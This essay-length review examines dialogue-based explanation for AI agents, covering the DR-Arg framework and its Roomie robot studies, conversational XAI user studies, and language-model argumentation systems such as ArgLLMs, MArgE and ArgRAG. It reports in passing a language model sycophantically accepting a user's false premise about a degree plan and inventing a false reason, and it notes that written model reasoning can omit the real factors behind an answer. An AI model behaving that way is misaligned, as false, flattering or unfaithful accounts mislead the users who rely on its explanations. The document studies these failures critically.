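Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg against a one-shot explanation in simulations and in a study with 97 people. Dialogue did better in both, but it also gave the explainee more information, so neither test shows how much the arguing itself contributed.

### How the solver picks its explanation

In both tests, the one-shot explanation came from the 2020 hitting-set solver, which looks for the fewest formulas the explainee has to add before her knowledge base entails the decision. Vasileiou and colleagues trace it on an example in bare letters, which fits a story about a parcel. Roomie concludes that the parcel is at the front door from five formulas:

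1. The parcel is at the front door or the back door.
2. If it is at the back door, the camera shows it.
3. The camera doesn't show it.
4. If it is at the back door, the dog is barking.
5. The dog isn't barking.

Roomie's owner knows formula 3 and one irrelevant fact. The solver then takes these steps:

- It tries adding nothing, which isn't enough. Without formulas 2 and 4, nothing else in the two knowledge bases would rule out the back door, so every explanation needs at least one of them.
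- It tries formula 2. The owner can now rule out the back door, but she doesn't know that the parcel must be at one of the two doors. Every explanation therefore needs formula 1.
- It tries formulas 1 and 2 together. With what she knows about the camera, they entail that the parcel is at the front door, and the solver stops.

The solver would have chosen formulas 1 and 4 if she had known about the dog instead of the camera. The explanation is short because it builds on what she knows and leaves out everything else, so it doesn't help her if she wonders why the dog is quiet.

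If the two knowledge bases conflict, the solver first deletes a minimal set of the explainee's formulas so that the rest are consistent with the explainer's knowledge base. In the nine-move example about Roomie's dock, it would have to delete e (cleaning is due) and either g or g∧a→¬f, the owner's two formulas about the sofa bed. Her similarity score after the explanation of c would then be 0.65 or 0.61, depending on which one it deletes. Vasileiou and colleagues report 0.50 for a one-shot update that deletes only e. The solver outputs only the formulas that support the decision, so the agent would have to tell the owner separately which formulas to give up.

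Even the smallest explanation can be long. On standard planning problems, the solver's explanations contained between 1 and 12 formulas. On logic problems from solver competitions, where the researchers had deleted or altered much of the explainee's knowledge base, one explanation contained 708 formulas. The solver found it in 92 seconds, but no person could take it in as a single message.

### What happened in the simulations

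For each simulation, Vasileiou and colleagues generated a random inconsistent knowledge base and removed a minimal set of formulas to make it consistent, which gave them KB_R. They built KB_E from the removed formulas, adding negations of formulas in KB_R if they needed more conflict. The conflict level c is the size of this conflicting part relative to KB_R, and they set it to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They then copied formulas from KB_R into KB_E until the two were about the same size, as long as KB_E stayed consistent. The topic was a single formula that KB_R entailed but KB_E did not.

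The table gives average results over five runs for the smallest and largest knowledge bases and one size in between. The time includes only the search for arguments, because the simulated parties communicate instantly.

| Formulas | Conflict level | Time | Moves | Updates to KB_E | Similarity gain, dialogue | Similarity gain, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 s | 21 | 5 | 11.50% | 9.00% |
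| 200 | 0.8 | 0.05 s | 9 | 2 | 9.95% | 9.10% |
| 8,000 | 0.2 | 7.6 s | 43 | 21 | 3.30% | 1.53% |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 5.6 s | 19 | 9 | 4.45% | 4.19% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 739 s | 402 | 192 | 38.00% | 21.92% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 863 s | 556 | 287 | 67.60% | 37.76% |

The one-shot explanation outperformed dialogue in two of the settings Vasileiou and colleagues tested, although they write that dialogue consistently did better. With 2,000 formulas and c = 0.2, the one-shot explanation gained 0.83 per cent and the dialogue 0.53 per cent. With 20,000 formulas and c = 0.4, the one-shot explanation gained 0.75 per cent and the dialogue 0.10 per cent. Both dialogues were short, at 5 and 9 moves. The results include no measure of spread, so these reversals could be due to chance, as could some of dialogue's narrower wins.

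The percentage gains are probably relative to the starting score rather than increases in percentage points. With equal weights, the literals can raise the score by at most 50 points, so a gain of 67.6 points would need at least 17.6 from shared formulas. With 800,000 formulas, the explainee would have to adopt about 145,000 of them, even if she also dropped every other formula she held. Over 287 updates, that is about 500 premises per argument, which seems unlikely. If the gains are relative, they look bigger at high conflict levels partly because the two knowledge bases have less in common at the start.

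### A score that favours longer explanations

The similarity score rises with nearly every formula the explainer passes to the explainee. The one-shot solver passes on as few formulas as it can. In a dialogue the explainer usually passes on more, because the topic grows with every question and the simulated explainee asks about everything the rules allow. With 600 formulas, the dialogue led to 5 updates and a gain of 2.83 per cent at c = 0.2, and to 29 updates and a gain of 11.57 per cent at c = 0.8. The one-shot gain rose only from 1.37 to 1.92 per cent over the same range.

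If Roomie sent all seven formulas in KB_R in one message, its owner would end with the same score as after the nine-move dialogue, 0.90, without asking or objecting to anything. By this measure, the best strategy for any explainer is to send its entire knowledge base, which model reconciliation was meant to avoid.

A fairer comparison could have the solver explain every decision that came up in the dialogue, or keep adding formulas until both methods had given the person the same number. If the dialogue still did better, it would have picked more useful formulas. Vasileiou and colleagues don't report how many formulas the one-shot explanations contained, so their results can't show whether dialogue picks better ones.

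The simulations are better evidence about feasibility. The solver worked from the explainee's exact knowledge base, while DR-Arg's explainer started without it and still brought her to the decision. But the dialogues would be far too long for people. At 20 seconds a move, a dialogue of the longest average length in the table would take about three hours.

### The study with people

Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 97 finished. All had at least an undergraduate education. They read a scenario in which they had just unpacked Roomie, a cleaning robot they had bought a month earlier. A red icon showed "DISCONNECTED", but the app showed the status as "connected". The internet cable was secure, and a flashing light next to the internet port suggested the port was in use.

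Everyone began with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group then received a one-shot explanation, which the researchers computed by treating the introduction as the human model. The other group received an answer and could reply by choosing from four scripted questions, each a counterargument to something Roomie had said. They could stop at any time.

Afterwards, all participants took a quiz of four multiple-choice questions. They earned $2.50 for taking part and a $2 bonus for correct answers. They also rated three statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined these ratings into a satisfaction score.

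| Group | People | Quiz score (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, and a gap of 2.3 correct answers out of 4 is very large, so luck is not a plausible explanation. It is harder to work out what caused the gap.

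### Why the one-shot group did worse than guessing

Each quiz question had four options, so a participant guessing at random would score 1 on average. The one-shot group averaged 0.30. That is about 15 correct answers out of 196, compared with about 49 expected from guessing, so something must have steered these participants towards wrong answers.

The introduction is the most likely cause. One question was why a light was flashing next to the internet port. The correct answer was that the battery was low, but participants could also choose "Internet port was in use", which the introduction had suggested. Another question was why the app showed Roomie as connected. The correct answer was that the app was outdated, but participants could also choose "All cables were securely connected", which they had read was true. Anyone who relied on the introduction would get both questions wrong unless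 the explanation corrected it.

A minimal explanation of why Roomie is disconnected doesn't need to mention the battery or the app. It should at least cover the first quiz question, which asked why Roomie had no internet connection; the answer was a hardware lock. But with about 15 correct answers in the whole group, at least two-thirds of its members must have got this question wrong too. Either the explanation left out the lock, or it described the lock in a way that most people didn't connect with the quiz. Either way, the study compared dialogue with a one-shot explanation that didn't get across to most people why Roomie was disconnected.

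The dialogue group, by contrast, could ask about the obstacles that the quiz covered, such as the expired licence, the low battery and the outdated app. Their scores rose with the number of questions they asked, as we would expect if each answer simply gave them another fact for the quiz. The menu may also have helped, since readers could see from the scripted objections what was worth asking about. Because the objections were scripted, the study didn't test whether people can come up with their own.

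The subgroup results add little evidence, because participants sorted themselves into the subgroups. People who asked several questions may have been more curious or more careful, and would perhaps have done better with any explanation. The 11 who asked only one question scored 1.18, close to what guessing would give, and did well only in comparison with a group that did worse than guessing. Their scores are weak support for Vasileiou and colleagues' conclusion that even a single interaction improves understanding.

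One of the three statements in the satisfaction score was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding." Agreeing with it expresses dissatisfaction, so the researchers should have reversed its scale, but they don't say whether they did. Even if they did, the statement partly measures the study's design, because the one-shot group wasn't allowed to ask further questions.

### An experiment that would isolate argument

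To find out whether arguing helps, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only how people receive them. Four randomly assigned groups would be enough for the Roomie scenario:

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | Choose objections from a menu and read Roomie's reply to each |
| Topic menu | Choose neutral topics, such as "the app", and read the same replies |
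| Transcript | Read someone else's complete dialogue, including the objections |
| Plain text | Read Roomie's replies as a single explanation |

The dialogue and topic-menu groups would have to go through every item before the quiz, so that nobody missed a fact by stopping early. If all four groups then scored alike, extra information would be enough to explain the original result. If the dialogue group beat the topic-menu group, objections would matter beyond letting people choose what to read next. If the dialogue group beat the transcript group, that would suggest that people have to take part in an argument to benefit from it. The researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

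The quiz would need to change too, since people can remember that a licence has expired without understanding what follows from it. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (XAI means explainable AI) describes a stricter test in which people predict what a model will do, both before and after a dialogue about it. A question about Roomie might be whether it would connect if its owner renewed the licence but kept the outdated app. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), a study in which people discuss a static explanation with a conversational agent, also measures their understanding before the discussion. In the Roomie study, a test before the explanation would have shown which wrong answers came from the introduction.

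### Conversation against written answers

Studies of conversational explanation outside formal argumentation have come closer to matching the information given in dialogue and one-shot explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a model that predicted hourly bike rentals, with graphs of how each factor affected its predictions. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made recognisable mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Part of the task was to notice these mistakes.

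One group could ask a chatbot based on a large language model for help with the graphs. The other had a fixed list of questions and answers on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover. After a practice phase with feedback, both groups made predictions and took a test without help.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
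| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in participants' own predictions (rentals per hour) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups predicted better than the model, whose average error was 120.6. But the study had no group without help, so the researchers can't tell whether either kind of help contributed. They also found that participants made only modest use of the help.

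With only 42 people in the study, the true advantage of either format could be more than half a standard deviation. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they expect, based on the small differences they found, that a much larger sample wouldn't change the result substantially. The study gives reason to doubt that conversation helps once the written alternative is good, but it can't show that the two are equivalent. It also provides little evidence about objections, because the chatbot answered questions about graphs and nobody had to defend a conclusion.

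### Correcting a mistake takes more than the right answer

The best support for exchanging counterarguments comes from a study of how people misread explanations. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. Participants often used the curve to judge which features had mattered most to the current score, which it can't show.

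The interviewers then gave participants a dashboard with a chart that did answer the question, and later a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. The mistake often persisted with both. One participant had ranked the features from the curves, and when the correct chart seemed to match that ranking, took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another read the correct explanation and still insisted on using the curve.

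Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation they have can't support their conclusion, then offers one that can answer their question. They tested it with 316 people, some of whom had no chatbot. Those with the chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. In a later test without the chatbot, people who had used it were significantly better at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation than people who had received only the explanation and a short note about its meaning.

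This fits the idea behind DR-Arg's refutations, which address the explainee's reason for expecting something else. A one-shot explanation that only adds correct premises could leave that reason in place, much as the dashboard did. But the comparison has the same weakness as the Roomie study, because the chatbot group received much more information and spent time asking questions.

The refutation may not need a dialogue either. Xuan and colleagues based their design partly on research into refutation texts, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. According to the studies they cite, such texts can change people's minds more effectively than correct information alone. An agent that can guess the person's objection could therefore answer it in a single explanation, though dialogue has the advantage that the agent doesn't have to guess.

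### When explanations make people too trusting

An explanation can also do harm by making people follow advice they should reject. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone. They could then change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time.

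Four of the five groups could also explore explanations of the advice. One used a dashboard and another used a chatbot with fixed menus. A third used a version of that chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own, and the fourth used a chatbot based on a large language model.

| Group | Average time | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
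|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 min | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 min | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot with the user's reasons | 45 min | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 62 min | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. The language-model chatbot had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the extra time didn't clearly improve decisions. The language-model result is somewhat less secure because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

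Conversation also did not clearly improve understanding. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the tests found no significant advantage. People who used the language-model chatbot were significantly worse than the other three groups at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI. Here, He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a fluent explanation leads people to believe they understand more than they do.

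The dashboard was itself interactive, so this study doesn't compare conversation with a single explanation. It is still relevant to DR-Arg's aim of understanding without agreement. The study's closest test of whether objecting keeps people from trusting the agent too much was the chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own. This chatbot didn't significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance. But participants couldn't use their reasons to attack the AI's, so a real exchange of counterarguments might do better.

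To find out, researchers would need an agent that, unlike Roomie, is sometimes wrong. They could then ask people why the agent decided as it did and whether they would follow its decision. Dialectical reconciliation would be working if people correctly stated the agent's reasons and still rejected its bad decisions.

### When one explanation is the better choice

A single explanation is better than a dialogue when the agent knows what the person is missing and the gap is small. If an engineer knows the robot well but has forgotten one precondition, the solver can find the missing formula, and a conversation would only delay her. This delay matters even more when someone has to act on the decision immediately.

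A one-shot explanation is also safer for people who won't ask questions. In the Roomie study, 11 of the 48 people in the dialogue group stopped after one question and learned little. Kruschel and colleagues' participants made only modest use of the assistance available to them, in sessions that lasted 74 minutes on average. A good written explanation gives the essential facts to everyone who reads it, whereas the explainer in DR-Arg can't volunteer anything.

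The case for dialogue is stronger when the agent doesn't know what the person believes, or when the smallest complete explanation is too long to read. Dialogue also suits someone with a particular reason to expect a different decision, because they can state that reason and get a reply. The evidence for this last advantage is still indirect, since it comes from Xuan and colleagues' chatbot rather than from formal arguments.

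An agent can combine a one-shot explanation with dialogue. A DR-Arg dialogue already opens with the explainer's first supporting argument, which is close to a one-shot explanation. The agent could add a reply to the objection it considers most likely, perhaps using an estimate of the person's beliefs like Persona's, and handle the rest in the conversation. Roomie might begin by saying that its internet port is locked because the licence has expired, and that the app shows "connected" only because it is outdated. Its owner would then know the answers to three of the four quiz questions before raising any objections, and could still ask about the flashing light.

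## Moving between natural language and formal arguments

DR-Arg's moves consist of formulas, which people don't use when they object to a robot's decision. In the Roomie and Persona studies, and with the tuition-fees chatbot, people chose from prepared replies. A robot in someone's home would have to deal with whatever its owner says. Large language models are the obvious choice for translation, since they can turn sentences into formulas and formulas back into sentences. But they make mistakes, and a wrong translation can change the robot's answer even if every later step is correct.

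### One objection, three translations

Suppose Roomie holds KB_R = {expired, expired → ¬connected, outdated}. Its licence has expired, an expired licence means no connection, and its owner's phone app is outdated. Roomie has already used the first two formulas to explain why it isn't connected. The owner replies, "But the app says you're connected." A system that let her speak freely would then take three steps:

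1. A language model turns her sentence into an argument, with premises and a claim.
2. A solver checks the argument and looks for a counterargument, using KB_R and the premises she has stated.
3. A language model puts the counterargument into words.

The first step is harder than it looks because she has stated only that the app shows "connected" (shows), and the language model has to supply the reason this means Roomie is connected. The table gives three constructed translations and the reply each produces under DR-Arg's rules, which favour short arguments and forbid repeating an argument.

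| Premises of her argument for "connected" | Roomie's counterargument | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| shows, ¬outdated, shows ∧ ¬outdated → connected | ⟨{outdated}, outdated⟩ | The app is outdated. |
| shows, shows → connected | Two equally short ones, both based on the expired licence | Either the display is wrong, for no stated reason, or the app can't be showing "connected" at all. |
| connected | None | Roomie has nothing to add. |

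Only the first translation leads to the fact that clears up the misunderstanding. The second leaves out the condition that the app must be up to date, and the third treats the app's message as her own unsupported claim.

The solver can't detect either mistake, because all three translations meet DR-Arg's four conditions for an argument. It can detect a translation whose premises don't entail its conclusion. If the owner says, "You only disconnect if the cable is out, and it's in," a language model might translate "only if" as "if" and write ¬cable → ¬connected. Together with cable, this doesn't entail connected, so the system could try again or ask her what she meant.

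Reading the argument back to her would catch some of the other mistakes. She would probably object if Roomie told her she had given no reason to think it was connected. But she might well agree that Roomie is connected whenever the app shows it, since people rarely think of exceptions to a rule until one comes up.

### Why a solver should judge the arguments

A language model could also skip the formulas and answer the owner directly. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. A user asks why a degree plan doesn't put the course Programming Fundamentals in semester 3. A language model without a solver accepts the question's assumption that semester 3 is impossible and falsely replies that placing the course there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to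 avoid contradicting the user. In the paper's system, a constraint solver first looks for a set of requirements that rules out the user's suggestion, and the language model only puts the solver's reasons into words.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, make a general case for this division of labour. Three of them also worked on DR-Arg. Formal argumentation produces results that people can verify, but it has depended on knowledge bases and rules written by hand. Language models can handle ordinary text, but their reasoning is approximate and largely opaque. The paper therefore proposes having a language model generate the arguments and the relations between them, and a solver decide which arguments are acceptable. Given the same arguments, the solver always reaches the same verdict. Each argument would link to the text it came from, so people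 could spot unsupported claims. The solver would recalculate the verdict whenever a user changed something.

In the paper's example, a system recommends medication X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, meaning a reason not to take X. The system records this as an attack on the argument that X treats Y effectively, and the recommendation may change to "avoid X".

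This example also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. A contraindication makes X unsuitable for this patient, but it doesn't make X less effective against Y. The attack should target the step from "X treats Y" to "prescribe X", making it an undercutter in ASPIC+. If the attack is in the wrong place, the system may still give the right advice, but its explanation would suggest that X doesn't work.

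### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

The best-tested systems of this kind decide whether a claim is true. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLMs, which prompt a language model to write one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. A deeper version also has the model write one argument for and one against each of these. The same model then rates every argument between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines the ratings.

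With the formula used in the main experiments, DF-QuAD, a claim that starts at v₀ and has one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength t ends at:

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − t) if s ≥ t
- v₀ − v₀(t − s) if s < t

The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5. A user who disagrees can change a rating. In one example, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument rated 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, so its rating was lowered to 0.5, which reversed the verdict.

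Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. Averaging their published results for the simpler version of ArgLLMs gives these figures:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the claim is true | 66% |
| Ask the model how confident it is in the claim | 66% |
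| Have the model reason step by step first | 68% |
| ArgLLM, with every claim starting at 0.5 | 60% |
| ArgLLM, with the model rating the claim first | 66% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as step-by-step reasoning. That is a fair description of the version in the last row, but that version is no more accurate than asking the model for its confidence. When the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy drops by about six percentage points.

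Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *MArgE* when they combined arguments from three small language models and had a stronger one, GPT-4o mini, rate them.

| Method | Misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model alone | 71.0% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| MArgE, with every claim starting at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
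| MArgE, with GPT-4o mini also rating the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Across all versions of MArgE, letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Ng and colleagues write that MArgE beats GPT-4o mini on two of the three sets without directly asking it about the claim. This seems to contradict their method, because the winning version asks GPT-4o mini to rate the claim on a scale from true to false.

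MArgE also offers some support for using a formula rather than a language model to reach the verdict. Ng and colleagues compared it with free debates judged by GPT-4o mini. When the models Llama and Phi debated the misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 59 to 84 per cent, depending on which model went first and which side each one took. MArgE scored about 82 per cent with the same two models.

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a language model's opinions, because its arguments are passages from external documents. The claim and every passage start with the same score of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and identifies which passages support or contradict each other. A formula then calculates the claim's final score. If every passage is irrelevant, the system uses the language model's own answer.

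With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim, ArgRAG judged 89.8 per cent of claims about public health correctly. The same model scored 83.8 per cent without any documents and 67.0 per cent when it read the passages and answered by itself. On claims by US presidential candidates, with evidence from Reddit, the figures were 80.4, 72.5 and 71.6 per cent. With an older model, GPT-3.5, ArgRAG's advantage over using no documents was only about one percentage point on the health claims and four on the political ones.

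ArgRAG still depends on correct labels. In Zhu and colleagues' example, two passages support the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance and one contradicts it, which gives the claim a score of 0.67. If the language model labelled the strongest supporting passage as contradicting the claim, the score would drop to about 0.41 and the system would reject the claim. A user who noticed the error could correct the label, which would restore the original result.

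The three systems treat whole sentences or passages as arguments, with no separate premises, so they avoid the hardest part of translating natural language for DR-Arg. The language model only has to decide whether one text supports or attacks another. The drawback is that a solver cannot check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

### Typing an objection

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application, built on ArgLLMs, that accepts objections in ordinary language. The user enters a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and sees a diagram of the arguments. She can then change a rating, add an argument or type new information into a chat window. The application identifies which argument the information supports or attacks, adds it to the diagram and recalculates the result. The paper reports no user study, so it isn't clear how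 often the application places objections correctly.

This is close to the pipeline for Roomie, but it isn't an explanation dialogue in DR-Arg's sense, because ArgLLM-App has no protocol for who may say what and no model of what the user understands. It also changes its own assessment in response to the user, whereas DR-Arg changes only the explainee's knowledge base. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to mediate explanations of plans. No published system appears to combine freely typed objections with DR-Arg's arguments and moves.

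### Accumulating errors and the time to find them

An explanation dialogue needs at least two translations per exchange, one in each direction. If a language model got each translation right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a dialogue with eight translations would be free of mistakes only 66 per cent of the time. Some mistakes would be harmless, but others would carry over into later turns, because DR-Arg lets each party reuse what is on record. Vasileiou and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a study in which language models did well on the separate tasks of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when the tasks were chained together.

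People could look for the mistakes themselves, but that takes time. ArgLLM-App allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so a single claim can have 72 arguments, even though the designers limit it to two levels to avoid overloading users. Whether inspecting and correcting arguments might take longer than doing the work without the system is a question raised in the position paper. That is a real possibility, given that using the chatbots in He and colleagues' loan study took people much more time without clearly improving their decisions.

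Generating and rating many arguments also takes a lot of computing. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests with the model gpt-oss-20b, a version of ArgLLMs processed 80 to 96 million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with 17 million for the model alone. The simplest form of ArgEval, the paper's own method, needed about 1.2 million. But it scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.96 for the model alone and 0.96 to 0.97 for ArgLLMs.

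Researchers have no good way to measure these trade-offs over a whole conversation. According to the position paper, current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, rather than exchanges over several turns. The paper calls for future tests that measure whether a system saves time and mental effort, whether people using it make fewer errors than people or AI alone, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes. For DR-Arg, a set of real objections with translations checked by experts would be useful. Researchers could then count how often a wrong translation changes the reply, which matters more than how often the formulas differ.

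The accuracy figures for ArgLLMs, MArgE and ArgRAG come from older models, and current ones may well translate better. But better translation wouldn't solve the problem of unstated assumptions, because the owner's sentence about the app doesn't show which of the first two readings is right.

### Which guarantees survive

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that guarantees from the formal layer depend on how accurately and completely a language model has extracted the arguments. This affects DR-Arg's theorems and the soundness results for other dialogue systems.

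- **Termination** depends on a finite stock of arguments, but if the owner types freely, every sentence could add formulas. "The app says you're online" repeats her earlier objection, but a translator that introduces a new symbol, online, would make it count as a new one. The system therefore has to recognise repetitions or limit the number of turns.
- **Success** depends on an update that uses Roomie's formulas, but the owner reads only a sentence. If the language model words "outdated" as "the app may be slow today", the formal record will show that she has learned something she was never told.
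- **Soundness** covers only the arguments on record, which may not be the arguments people had in mind. If the translator drops an objection, the solver can't take it into account, and the decision looks better supported than it is.

Freedman and colleagues prove a different guarantee for ArgLLMs, called contestability. Strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening an argument against it never raises the score. They also write that a user's intervention will have a measurable effect, but their theorem for DF-QuAD doesn't guarantee this. If a claim already has a supporting argument of strength 1, adding another doesn't change the score. They show that a different formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. Neither version prevents mistaken users from overturning a correct verdict.

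### Do the arguments show how the model decided?

A language model can write a convincing argument for a decision it reached another way. Mirsky and colleagues note that even the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers can omit factors that influenced the answer. Translating that reasoning into formal logic would make it tidier, but no more accurate as an account of how the model reached its answer.

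The best reply is to calculate the decision from the arguments, as ArgLLMs do, instead of adding arguments to a decision the model has already made. Freedman and colleagues compare ArgLLMs to decision trees, whose rules are a faithful explanation because the tree reaches its result by applying them. It doesn't matter whether the language model had other reasons for producing an argument, because the argument affects the verdict only through its rating and its place in the diagram. Anyone can check this by changing the rating and recalculating.

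This reply is sound, but it doesn't explain the ratings. Freedman and colleagues' opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument is rated 0.85, the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these arguments would raise a starting score of 0.5 to 0.575. To end at 0.75, the claim would have had to start at about 0.71, so the arguments would have added only about 0.04. The explanation is faithful to the calculation, but most of the final score comes from a starting score that the model doesn't justify.

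The accuracy results suggest this is a general problem, since ArgLLMs and MArgE are both much more accurate when a model rates the claim itself. Starting every claim at 0.5 makes the reply stronger but lowers accuracy. Even with this starting value, a model's prior leaning toward the claim may raise its rating of the supporting argument. ArgRAG fares better because people can check its labels by reading the passages.

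Whether the formal arguments give Roomie's actual reasons depends on what makes its decisions. If a planner derives them from KB_R, the arguments give the actual grounds, and a language model that translates them can distort only the wording. If a neural network makes the decisions, KB_R is someone's description of the network, and the owner could complete a successful dialogue but be given reasons that played no part in the decision. The owner can check by changing one of the stated reasons and watching what Roomie does. If Roomie says it is staying in its dock because there are guests and quiet mode is on, switching off quiet mode should change what it does, unless it has another reason to stay.
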